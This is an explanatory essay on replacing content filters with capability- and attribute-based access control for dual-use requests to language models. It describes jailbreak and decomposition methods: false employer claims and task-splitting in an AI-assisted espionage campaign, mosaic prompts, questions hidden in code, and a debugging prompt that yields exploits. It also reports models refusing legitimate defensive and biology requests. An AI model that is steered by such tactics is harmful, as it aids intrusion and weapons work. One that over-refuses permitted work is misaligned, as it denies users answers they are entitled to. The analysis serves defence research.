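# Can capability-based access control replace content filtering for dual-use requests to language models?

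## Dual-use requests, content filters and access control

A dual-use request to a language model is one whose answer can serve either legitimate or harmful ends, depending on who uses it and why. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this to design a vaccine that the immune system will respond to, but someone else could use the same facts to help a virus escape the immune system. Companies that provide language models mostly handle such requests with content filters, which decide from the text of a request or answer whether the model should help. Access control, an older method from computer security, might replace these filters for dual-use requests. Under access control, a system checks who is asking and what that person is allowed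 to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already gives some vetted users help that it withholds from the public.

### What a provider can know about the sender

Suppose the vaccine researcher and the person planning harm send the antibody question in the same words, each from a new account. The provider has the text, and perhaps an email address and a payment card for each. None of that shows where either person works or what either will do with the answer.

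A user's account history gives the provider somewhat more evidence. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 article by an AI security company about the same problem in cybersecurity, suggests looking at how long someone has used the system and how their questions have developed. A new user who immediately asks for advanced exploitation techniques raises different concerns from a long-standing user with a record of defensive research. This history is useful, although a patient attacker could presumably build it up on purpose. For anything more, the provider has to ask for proof from outside the conversation, from a phone number to a full "know your customer" check like those banks carry out.

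The researcher might add that she works on vaccines, but the other sender can type the same line. Irregular gives a cybersecurity example, a harmful query that opens with "In order to test for bugs in my own system…", and points out that users can also split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls what the two senders typed a "claimed identity", meaning personal attributes that someone has declared but nobody has yet validated or verified.

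A large provider may be able to verify little about its users. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The controls required Anthropic to block foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the government lifted the controls.

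Nationality is fairly easy to verify because passports record it, but no document records what a person means to do with an answer. A provider can at most verify facts that make harm less likely, such as a post at a vaccine laboratory or a biosafety certificate, and it is uncertain how well such facts indicate good intentions.

### The two kinds of content filter

Some content filtering happens inside the model, which developers train to refuse certain requests. The model keeps its knowledge of virology, for example, but shares it selectively, depending on how legitimate and harmless a request appears. As Wybitul points out, every cue for that judgement comes from the user, in the request or earlier in the chat. Attackers exploit this by inventing a context that makes their request look legitimate.

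The other kind of filter is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that runs alongside the model and flags text on forbidden subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, describes an input classifier, which checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which checks the model's answer as it appears, without access to the prompt.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gaps left by checking prompts and answers separately. Some attackers had scattered the pieces of a harmful question through computer code and told the model to reassemble them, so that the prompt looked harmless. Others had told the model to refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless when read alone. The paper introduces an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with its prompt. People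 whom Anthropic had recruited to break the safeguards found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate.

The final version also uses a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probe screens all traffic with little computation and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a larger classifier. In a trial, this system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

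These are large improvements in detecting disguised harmful content, but the antibody question contains nothing disguised. Each of these filters works on the prompt, the answer, both, or (in the case of the probe) numbers that the model derives from them. If a researcher and an attacker hold word-for-word identical conversations, the filter has no basis for treating them differently. A more accurate classifier can better separate permitted text from forbidden text, but it will still either allow both people or block both.

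Better classification unblocked many biology requests to Anthropic's Fable 5, but not all. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a less able model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut these diversions by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork then mostly went through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design did not. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

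Legitimate research in those fields can itself involve dangerous materials. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came out of research in which scientists isolated the snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic planned to offer researchers in these fields "trusted access", meaning that it would check the users.

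### Access control from the beginning

Much of the vocabulary of access control goes back to the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and which it can therefore hold accountable. For a language model, the principal is the person, organisation or program on whose authority a request arrives. A resource is anything that the system protects, usually a file or a database, but it could also be a model's help with virology. A permission allows one particular form of access, such as reading a file without changing it. A credential is evidence that the provider can check to establish who a principal is or what it may do.

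Authentication establishes who the principal is, and authorisation grants that principal access to something. Checking the vaccine researcher's passport authenticates her, but someone still has to decide whether a person in her position may receive detailed answers about viral proteins. Sandhu and Samarati stress in *Authentication, Access Control, and Intrusion Detection* that access control assumes that users have been correctly identified, so the system can fail either by mistaking one person for another or by giving the right person the wrong permissions. They add that neither step stops authorised users from misusing their access. To address such misuse, an organisation needs auditing, which means recording what users request and examining the records afterwards.

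Authentication has to come from something other than the sender's own message. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) illustrates this with an idealised system in which programs interact only by sending each other messages. If program number 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45, 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The system adds the first number, and the sender cannot change it. Another program that learns this number still cannot send messages under it, so it does not work like a password. When a user types "I am a vaccine researcher" into a chat, that claim is like the 31, 45, 9, because the user supplies it. A content filter has only what the user supplies, whereas access control depends on an identifier like 6389 that the user cannot change.

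Lampson then describes permissions with a table, the access matrix. It has a row for each party that may act (Lampson calls these "domains") and a column for each thing to protect. If the matrix is *A*, the cell *A*[*i*, *j*] lists everything that party *i* may do with resource *j*. The rule is that *i* may perform an operation on *j* exactly when that operation appears in the cell. A small invented matrix for a model provider could look like this:

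| | General biology answers | Detailed virology answers | Help with writing exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vaccine researcher** | ask | ask, pass on | – |
| **Security tester** | ask | – | ask |
| **Unverified account** | ask | – | – |

"Pass on" means the researcher may extend her permission to someone else, such as a member of her laboratory. Lampson's matrix marks this with a "copy flag" on the permission. An empty cell means refusal. Sandhu and Samarati call this default a closed policy. An open policy lists what is forbidden and allows everything else. A model behind a content filter is closer to an open policy, because it answers unless something flags the text.

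The person planning harm is in the bottom row unless they can obtain a credential that moves them up, and rewording a request won't change what that row contains. In Lampson's setting, a program requests a file by name, so the system can tell which column to look in. But the antibody question arrives without a label that assigns it to "general biology" or "detailed virology". Something has to classify it, and the obvious candidate is software that reads the question or the answer.

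In a large system most cells of the matrix are empty, so designers rarely store the whole table. They can store it by columns, giving each resource an access-control list of the principals who may use it. The list for detailed virology answers would contain only the researcher. They can also store it by rows, so that each principal holds a list of its own permissions, which security engineers call capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to the thing named on it.

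Access-control lists and capability lists make different administrative jobs easy. With an access-control list, a provider can see who has access to virology answers and can cut everyone off by emptying that list. But to find everything one researcher can access, it has to check the list for every resource. Capability lists make it easy to look up one researcher's access, but laborious to find or remove everyone who has access to a given resource. They also suit a service that runs on many machines, because the user can authenticate once, collect capabilities and present them to each machine.

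Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that access-control lists and capabilities differ in more than how they arrange the same information. The access matrix is a snapshot and leaves out the rules by which permissions change hands, which differ between the two kinds of system. A user under an access-control list also has to name a resource separately from having permission to use it, while a capability can both name the resource and grant permission.

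### "Capability" in security and in AI

In AI, "capability" means what a model can do, which is unrelated to its meaning in computer security. Anthropic, for example, uses "frontier capabilities" in biology to describe Fable 5's skill at biological tasks. "Capability-based access control" could therefore suggest restricting what a model can do, but to a security engineer it means a scheme in which users present unforgeable tickets. The two meanings are easy to confuse when discussing dual-use requests, because a provider might well issue a capability in the security sense to unlock a capability in the AI sense. From here on, "capability" has only the security meaning, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use, and "ability" means what a model can do.

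### What replacing a filter would mean

Access control could replace content filters in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, no safeguard reads the text. The provider checks the principal, then grants or withholds access to something already separate, such as a different model. Once principals have access, all their requests go through. In the weak sense, software still reads the text, but only to determine its subject. It might label the antibody question as virology, and the provider would then check the principal's permissions to decide whether to answer. Wybitul proposes replacement in the weak sense.

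Anthropic's 2026 releases combine elements of access control and content filtering. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which Anthropic released to the public with strong safeguards and to a small group of trusted partners with fewer. The partners' version still had some safeguards, so access control did not fully replace filtering even there. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a later version, describes access for vetted organisations, with separate verification programmes through which life scientists and security teams can apply for advanced abilities.

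If access control replaces content filters in the strong sense, nothing reads the text, so a stolen or wrongly issued credential gives its holder access to everything it unlocks, and no later check will catch what they request. In the weak sense, software still reads the text to find its subject. A user can try to hide the subject, much as attackers hid questions in computer code, and the system may then never require a credential. Weak replacement therefore keeps some of the problems of content filters, but the software would no longer have to guess a stranger's purpose from their words. The open questions are whether strong replacement can work for any dual-use requests, and how much weak replacement would help with the rest.

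## The argument for checking authority instead of text

Under Wybitul's proposal, a model would refuse dual-use requests by default, and users would unlock restricted subjects by passing checks, with stricter checks for more dangerous subjects. In his example from pathogen biology, anyone can ask about basic biology. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, require proof of identity, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A vaccine researcher who asked about these proteins without a certificate would get a message saying she needed one.

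Wybitul does not set out his argument as a list, but it rests on four premises:

1. Whether the answer to a dual-use request does harm depends on who asks and why.
2. Users can invent any context that they supply in the text.
3. Verified credentials are hard to invent.
4. The provider can tell which answers need a credential.

If all four are true, a provider should decide these requests by the user's credentials.

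### Which requests depend on who asks

The first premise is true of dual-use requests by definition, but how many dangerous requests it covers still needs testing. Some answers may be too dangerous to give even to most people with good credentials, and others may be so widely known that restricting them achieves little.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biology questions along these lines. Its benchmark contains 542 questions written by specialists. Under its scheme, models should answer 144 of them for anyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses, and models should answer these only for verified scientists. The remaining 249 concern the knowledge most useful for causing a catastrophe. Models should refuse to answer these for nearly everyone, including scientists with ordinary credentials, with exceptions only for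 biosecurity specialists who have passed deeper vetting.

Irregular focuses more on the harmless end of the scale. Techniques taught to undergraduates are easy to find elsewhere, so a model adds little risk by explaining them. Expert knowledge is harder to find, and most of the few people who need it work for known organisations that could pass a check. Irregular therefore recommends requiring verification only above some level of technical complexity. By that test, Wybitul may have placed the antibody question too high on his scale, since immunology textbooks cover the basics of what antibodies recognise.

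### Context that users invent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic believed the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. According to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful work, so the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. They also used software that split the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work with little supervision. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic banned the accounts.

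A false story about an employer helped attackers get past the model's training, which is good evidence for the second premise. Checking the employer would have tested that story directly, although a state-backed group might have managed to forge or steal proof of employment.

A provider could train its models to distrust such stories, but honest users tell them too. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that students made to language models during a US cyber defence competition. All the students were defending systems with the organisers' permission. The three models, all from 2024, refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned this permission and 11.6% of the others.

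The gap might exist because students mentioned their permission mostly when asking for something that sounded dangerous. To test this, the researchers reworded the refused requests to omit any mention of permission. On the same set of tasks, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so most of the gap seems to come from the statement itself. Newer models may behave differently, but they still can't check such a statement by reading it, so they will help liars if they trust it and refuse people who are telling the truth if they treat it as a warning sign.

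### Splitting a harmful project into harmless questions

The espionage group divided its campaign into small tasks, which points to a separate weakness of content filters. A person can often break a harmful project into questions that each look innocent, ask them separately and combine the answers, so the model never produces anything that a filter would forbid. Wybitul sees this as the main danger of answering dual-use requests too freely.

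*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls these questions "mosaic prompts". One example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and consists of functions that can each be harmless on their own. The method only works if the user knows how the pieces fit together. Even so, the paper concludes that filtering is a security problem that better machine learning will not solve, and suggests access controls as one way to manage it.

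A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, automated the splitting. They gave a small model a multiple-choice question about hazardous biology or chemistry. The small model wrote innocent-looking subquestions, put them to a larger model behind a content filter, and used the replies to answer the original question. To measure how much it learned, the researchers compared the probability it gave to the correct answer before (*p*) and after (*q*) the exchange:

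leakage = *q* × log(*q*/*p*)

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the small model became. Multiplying by *q* gives more weight to cases where it ended up close to certain. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although both are ninefold.

On the biology questions, splitting produced an average leakage of 0.95 with one small model and 0.59 with another, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for an established method of tricking the larger model into answering directly. Splitting also set off the filter less often. Glukhov and colleagues proved that any defence that guarantees a limit on this leakage must also make the model less useful, because honest users want some of the same information.

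A provider could respond by looking for sets of requests that add up to something harmful. That works if one account sends them all, but an attacker can spread them over several accounts that the provider can't connect. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove that reading the requests more carefully does not help in this situation. They show that the provider sees exactly the same thing whether three strangers ask three harmless questions for their own reasons or a single attacker asks those questions from three accounts and combines the answers. Even perfect understanding of the text would not tell the provider which case it was in.

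The provider can then stop the attacker only by also refusing honest users. If the attacker gets one attempt at each question, the lowest success rate that any defence can achieve is

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

where *B* is the average number of honest requests that the defence blocks, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop the attacker every time. Suppose a project needs three answers, and 50 honest users also want the least popular of them. *D* is then 50, and to halve the attacker's chance of success the provider has to turn away 25 honest users on average.

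Attackers succeed even more often when they can retry. Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on artificial cybersecurity tasks, allowing each to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. When the kinds of task were new to the defences and many honest users were asking for the same pieces, every defence within those limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt. By the second attempt, all attacks had succeeded.

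The defence worked better when honest users kept returning under accounts that the provider recognised and the attacker always used new ones. An ideal defence could then stop every attack limited to one attempt by blocking newcomers, while refusing about 0.8% of the honest requests for those pieces. But when the defence could refuse at most 1% of those honest requests, the attacker's success rate rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

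### What refusal by default changes

Under Wybitul's scheme, the provider withholds every restricted piece of information from everyone without the right credential. It therefore does not have to work out who is combining which answers, and an attacker gains nothing by opening new accounts and asking again. Sun and colleagues suggest several ways around their result, including "scoped authorization", meaning permission limited to particular uses, and reliable links between accounts and real people.

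Refusal by default still blocks every honest user who lacks a credential, which in the example above could mean all 50. But those who can pass the check can still get answers, whereas a filter that blocks 25 people at random gives them no remedy.

The scheme also protects only against projects that need at least one restricted part. Wybitul suggests that experts divide work with a dangerous pathogen into parts, such as obtaining it and growing it, and rate each part separately. He cites as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that lists the ingredients of some weapons as well as the weapons themselves. He accepts that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs. Restricting any of those parts would burden many legitimate users, but leaving them all open would let the attacker through.

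An attacker can also ask a different provider's model. BioTIER says models should refuse to answer 398 of its questions for the general public, but the openly available model DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of them. Marshall and colleagues recorded only whether a model gave a substantive answer, so some of its answers may have been wrong or too vague to use. Still, a company that checks credentials can restrict access only to help that its model gives and freely available models don't.

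### Identity and intent

A credential is harder to fake than a claim in a chat because someone other than the user vouches for it. For moderately risky subjects, Wybitul proposes commercial identity checks or systems such as ORCID, which gives researchers a permanent identifier. Anyone can register with ORCID, so an identifier alone proves little. He expects these checks mainly to deter misuse and leave records for investigators. For the riskiest subjects, he would rely on existing certificates, such as government approval to handle dangerous pathogens.

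But even a genuine credential does not reveal intent. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores reached US senators and news organisations, killing five people and sickening 17 others. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), genetic analysis traced the spores to a flask maintained by Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's research institute for infectious diseases. The department concluded that he alone had sent the letters. Ivins died in July 2008, before prosecutors could seek an indictment, so no court tested that conclusion.

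If the department was right, no check on Ivins's identity or employment would have stopped him, because his position at the institute was real. The restrictions on access did help investigators afterwards. They had considered more than 1,000 people as suspects, but once they identified the flask in 2007, they could concentrate on the few who had been able to reach it. They could also clear Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the institute who had been publicly known as a suspect since 2002. Hatfill had had access to the same strain of anthrax, but never to that flask. A model provider's records of who received which answers could narrow a search in the same way, though only after someone had noticed the harm.

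The Ivins case shows that verified insiders can be dangerous, but not how often they are. A credential could still be useful if misuse is much rarer among the people who hold it than among the public. It is harder to estimate how much damage the few malicious holders could do with a model's help. Their training and laboratories may let them act on an answer that would be useless to an amateur, but they may also know the answer already. The more harm a single misuse could cause, the less a provider should rely on credentials that show only identity and employment. This supports BioTIER's policy of refusing the most dangerous questions even to most verified scientists.

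Credentials can also exclude the wrong people. Some countries have no equivalent of a given biosafety certificate, so a legitimate researcher there may have no way to qualify. Wybitul suggests that providers approve such people manually until they can arrange something better with local authorities. He also warns that linking real names to sensitive questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, which a researcher might reasonably want to avoid even if she could pass the check.

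### Recognising which answers need a credential

The fourth premise brings content classification back, since Wybitul's system has to label each answer by subject as the model produces it. If the classification is certain and the user lacks the credential, the system refuses. If it is uncertain, the system might let the answer through with extra logging, or review it first. Wybitul considers separate models for different users, but thinks a provider might need dozens of them, which would be impractical. He also sketches a single model with restricted knowledge in separate "expert modules", which he had not tested. His most practical option is a classifier like the ones providers already use as filters.

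Sun and colleagues found evidence suggesting that software can recognise the subject of a request much more easily than the sender's purpose. They scored requests with eight methods and measured how often each method scored a request for part of a harmful task higher than an ordinary, unrelated one. Five of the methods did so about 97 to 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then compared attackers' requests with honest requests for the same pieces. Several methods at first separated the two almost perfectly because the honest requests all began with the same stock phrase. After the researchers deleted it, every method scored between 49% and 54%. The methods could identify a request's technical purpose, but not whether an attacker had sent it.

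These were artificial programming tasks, so the figures may not apply to biology, where experts would first have to agree on the boundaries between categories. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for clear cases, but access control would then depend on a classifier that can be wrong.

### Requests now refused and requests now answered

Whether verification is worthwhile depends on how models handle requests today. Some models refuse many harmless questions. BioTIER classifies some questions as ones a model should refuse and others as ones anyone should be able to ask. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the first group but answered only 76.3% of the second. Its mistakes were mostly on harmless questions close to dangerous subjects.

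Verification clearly benefits users whose requests a model now refuses, since they can pass the check and get an answer or ignore it and be no worse off. Wybitul argues that safety need not suffer, because the provider can make the checks strict enough to deter nearly all attackers. Some risk remains, since a verified insider could get answers that the model previously refused to everyone.

Verification involves a trade-off for requests that models now answer. A student who asks the antibody question today may get an immediate reply. Under Wybitul's scheme, she would need a biosafety certificate that she probably doesn't have. In return, the scheme would make it harder for attackers to gather information for a harmful project piece by piece.

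Wybitul estimates the inconvenience in an extreme case where every question about pathogens requires verification. He used a dataset of one million anonymised conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, which Anthropic had grouped by topic. Topics whose descriptions contained terms such as "virus", "bacteria" and "infect" made up 0.85% of the total. A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98%.

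The 0.85% is a rough figure. Wybitul's search terms also included "neuro" and "genet", which would match many conversations unrelated to pathogens, so the true share on those versions could be lower. But the dataset leaves out companies and laboratories that use Claude in other ways, and they may ask about pathogens more often. An average over all users also doesn't show how unevenly the checks would affect people, since a virologist might run into them every day while most people would never notice them.

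Wybitul compares his estimate with the roughly 0.5% of queries that he says existing classifiers refuse by mistake, and he concludes that providers would probably accept the extra friction. But the two figures measure different things, because a mistaken refusal denies the user an answer, while a verification request delays the answer for users who can pass and denies it only to those who can't.

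Wybitul puts the cost of an identity check at under $2 per user, paid once. A provider could probably absorb that, but it covers only proof of identity. A biosafety certificate, which his own example requires for the antibody question, takes training and usually a suitable employer. Asking only for identity would burden users less, but the provider would learn less about whether they had a legitimate use for the answer. Wybitul recommends introducing the checks for some users first, measuring how many legitimate requests they obstruct, and adjusting their strictness separately for each field.

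## Attribute-based access control and the problem of labelling answers

Once a provider has verified some facts about its users, it needs rules for turning those facts into decisions about requests. One general way to write them is attribute-based access control (ABAC), which Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define for US government agencies in NIST's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*. An ABAC system decides each request by testing a rule against facts called attributes. These can describe the user (the "subject"), the resource (the "object"), the action (such as reading or editing), or the environment (such as the time of day or the user's device).

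The guide gives the example of Nancy Smith, a nurse practitioner in a hospital's cardiology department. A rule lets all nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients, and the system applies it by checking her job and department against the label on the records. If she moves to another department, the hospital updates one fact about her, and her access changes at the next request. A nurse practitioner who joins cardiology later gets access without anyone editing the rule.

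ABAC systems usually divide this work among several components. A policy enforcement point intercepts each request and allows or blocks it. A policy decision point evaluates the rule using facts from attribute sources, which in the hospital would include the staff database and the labels on the files. With a language model, the enforcement point would sit between the user and the model and could hold back an answer until the decision arrives.

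Role-based access control, an older method, gives permissions to roles such as "security tester" and assigns people to those roles. Hu and colleagues treat a role as one kind of attribute, and note that roles alone often can't express the policies that organisations want. For example, the role "security tester" doesn't record whether someone is using a company laptop today. If a company wanted separate permissions for 3 testing teams and 20 client systems, it might need 60 roles. Under ABAC, a single rule could compare the tester's team with the team assigned to each system.

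### A policy for writing exploits

Suppose a provider is willing to help professional testers write exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to break into a system. It could set four conditions:

| Condition | Kind of attribute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The provider has verified the user's employer | Subject | The provider's own check of company records |
| The user belongs to an approved testing team | Subject | The employer's staff directory |
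| The exploit targets a named system that the employer may test | Object | A register of signed client agreements |
| The employer manages the user's device | Environment | The employer's device-management service |

The provider refuses unless all four hold. Now suppose a tester at a verified security firm asks for an exploit for a flaw in a client's payroll server:

1. The enforcement point holds the request while software labels it "exploit development".
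2. The decision point looks up the tester's employer and team, and both pass.
3. It finds the payroll server in the register, and the device service confirms that the laptop belongs to the firm.
4. The enforcement point lets the model answer and records the exchange.

That evening, the tester sends the same prompt from a home computer. The employer, team and target still meet the policy, but the device does not, so the provider refuses and can explain why.

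Someone with no verified employer then pastes in part of a program and asks the model to fix any bugs and write a test showing that each fix works. The software labels this "routine debugging", which anyone may request, so the decision point never applies the four conditions. But a test may have to trigger a security flaw to show that it is gone, so the answer could contain a working exploit. The system let this user through because it mislabelled the request, not because the user forged an attribute.

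The condition about the target is also weaker than it looks. Pasted code rarely shows whose server runs it, so the tester could name the payroll server while working on something else. Even if the tester is honest, an exploit for the payroll server may work against every other organisation that runs the same software.

### Labelling something that does not exist yet

The hospital can label a patient's folder, and correct a wrong label, before Nancy Smith asks to read it. ABAC has always allowed software to assign these labels, since according to Hu and colleagues an object may get its attributes from its creator or from automated scanning tools. Nancy also doesn't decide what the folder contains. A model's answer, however, doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and the wording of the request shapes what it contains.

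The rule can be written as

allow(*u*, *x*) holds exactly when *c*(*x*) ∈ *P*(*u*)

where *u* is the user, *x* is the answer, *c*(*x*) is the category to which the answer belongs, and *P*(*u*) is the set of categories that this user may receive under the current circumstances. The provider can work out *P*(*u*) from verified attributes. In the hospital, *c*(*x*) is also on record. For a language model, software has to estimate it from the text. If *ĉ*(*x*) is the estimate, the rule that the provider actually applies is *ĉ*(*x*) ∈ *P*(*u*).

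An answer may also belong to several categories. A reply about vaccine design could combine textbook immunology with restricted details about a virus. The safe rule is to require permission for every category in the answer, but one restricted sentence can then block a page of harmless text.

The provider also has to choose when to estimate the label. If it labels the question, it has to predict what the model will write. If it labels the answer as the model produces it, the user may see part of a restricted passage before the software detects the restricted content. Labelling the complete answer before showing it avoids both problems but makes every user wait.

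### Judging the subject instead of the intent

The software that estimates *c*(*x*) is a classifier, so ABAC still requires reading the text. The classifier's task is easier, though, since Sun and colleagues found that software recognises a request's subject much more reliably than its sender's purpose.

Subject labels are also easier to teach to a model. Two virologists can read an answer and discuss whether it belongs under "detailed virology", and their verdict can be used as training data. Labelling the same answer by intent would require finding out what the user later did with it.

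Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 already sort requests largely by subject. In cybersecurity, they block both requests that Anthropic considers harmful, such as building a chain of exploits, and those it considers ambiguous, such as finding vulnerabilities, which defenders also need to do. To improve the biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules defining which topics to block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It did not try to train the classifier to recognise bad intentions. With ABAC, a provider could keep the same labels but check the user instead of blocking the request.

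Attribute-based access control (ABAC) would wrongly refuse fewer requests than a filter. Suppose 10,000 ordinary programming requests arrive, 1,000 of them from testers who meet all the conditions for exploit development. If the software wrongly labels 1% of the testers' requests and 1% of everyone else's as exploit development, a filter that blocks this label refuses 100 requests. ABAC refuses 90, because the 10 mislabelled requests from testers pass the check.

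But ABAC doesn't reduce misses. If the same software fails to recognise 2% of real exploit requests from unverified users, those requests get through under either system. A wrong label changes the outcome only when it moves an answer into or out of *P*(*u*).

A provider could reduce misses by labelling more broadly. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With ABAC, a provider could widen the margin without blocking verified users, but honest users without credentials, such as hobbyist programmers, would be blocked more often.

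A well-disguised request may go undetected even with a wide margin. Wybitul notes that providers sometimes monitor a model with a less able classifier to avoid slowing down answers, and that attackers can exploit the difference in ability. He suggests tighter restrictions for users who repeatedly break the rules, which would help against someone who keeps rewording a request from one account.

### When people disagree about the label

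Some labelling errors have no agreed correction. Before the June 2026 export controls, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, which is close to the debugging request in the example above.

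Anthropic considered the result routine defensive work. It later reported that every other model it tested, including several much less capable ones, could write the same demonstration. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

The provider would have to decide where to draw this boundary before any classifier could learn it. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Under ABAC, verified developers could avoid these additional false flags if the rule gave them access to the category.

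### Google DeepMind's permission check

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how such a check might fit into a model's operation. They begin with the drawbacks of two simpler methods. Restricting an entire model to a small group also denies everyone else its harmless abilities, while removing a dangerous ability may make the model useless to legitimate researchers.

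Alternatively, the provider makes the full model widely available and reviews users who want its dual-use abilities. Applicants might have to state what they intend to do and show government identification. The provider could also check them against lists of known terrorists and look through their past queries. When a detector later flags an attempt to use a restricted ability, a separate layer checks whether that user has passed the review. Most people would never encounter this check because they would never ask for anything restricted.

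Shah and colleagues say that simple jailbreaks, meaning prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, could not bypass this layer. That seems right for the permission record, but the check runs only after the detector has recognised the attempt, so a disguised prompt could avoid the check, as the debugging request did. Shah and colleagues recommend combining detection methods that fail in different ways, which should make such evasion harder.

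The design still takes some account of intent. After approving someone, the provider would monitor whether their queries matched the purpose they had declared. Shah and colleagues borrow some warning signs from banking, such as a sudden rise in activity or a change in who owns the account. Comparing queries with a written statement should be easier than guessing a stranger's purpose. The mismatch is obvious if someone approved for vaccine research starts asking for exploits, but it would be much harder to notice a vaccine researcher who misused answers about vaccines.

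As described, the permission layer checks only whether a user has passed the review. A provider could use attribute-based access control (ABAC) to grant narrower permissions, for example by approving someone for virology but not for exploits. The paper calls access control for AI an emerging area and reports no trial of this design.

### The June 2026 directive

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a directive under export control law that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein says it was the first use of such controls to restrict access to an AI model. In ABAC terms, the directive allowed a request only if the user was not a foreign national, so it tests the part of an ABAC rule that concerns the user.

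This rule needed no classifier to label answers, because the protected resource was each model as a whole. Rozenshtein suggests that export law might also cover particular outputs, such as help with cyberattacks. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the department's letter named the models and did not mention individual outputs. A rule about outputs would have required someone to label them. Because the ban applied to whole models, it covered help with essays as well as exploits.

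The rule relied on an attribute more complicated than passport nationality. According to the Harvard Law Review, the legal definition of a foreign national leaves out US citizens and lawful US residents, and includes organisations incorporated outside the United States. A check based only on passports would have wrongly excluded a Japanese citizen living lawfully in California, and would not have shown where a business customer was incorporated.

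Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and had to comply immediately. In its statement that day, it said only that it had to disable both models for all customers "to ensure compliance". It later explained that it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Rozenshtein had already said that the company could not sort its users by nationality, and the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka says that Anthropic did not collect this information. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could probably have applied the rule to them, because an employer usually knows its staff's immigration status, but it had no comparable records for its customers.

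An ABAC system that refuses by default also refuses when an attribute is missing. Here the attribute was missing for almost every customer, so a rule meant to block foreign nationals also blocked Americans.

With more notice, Anthropic might have kept the models available to some users. It was introducing new identity checks at about that time, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports speculation that it could use them to admit people who proved their US citizenship. Lawful residents would have needed to show other documents. People who use a model through another company's product would have been harder still to check, because the provider may know only the company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an alert from another law firm, advises AI developers and their customers to consider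 whether they need controls to check users' nationality.
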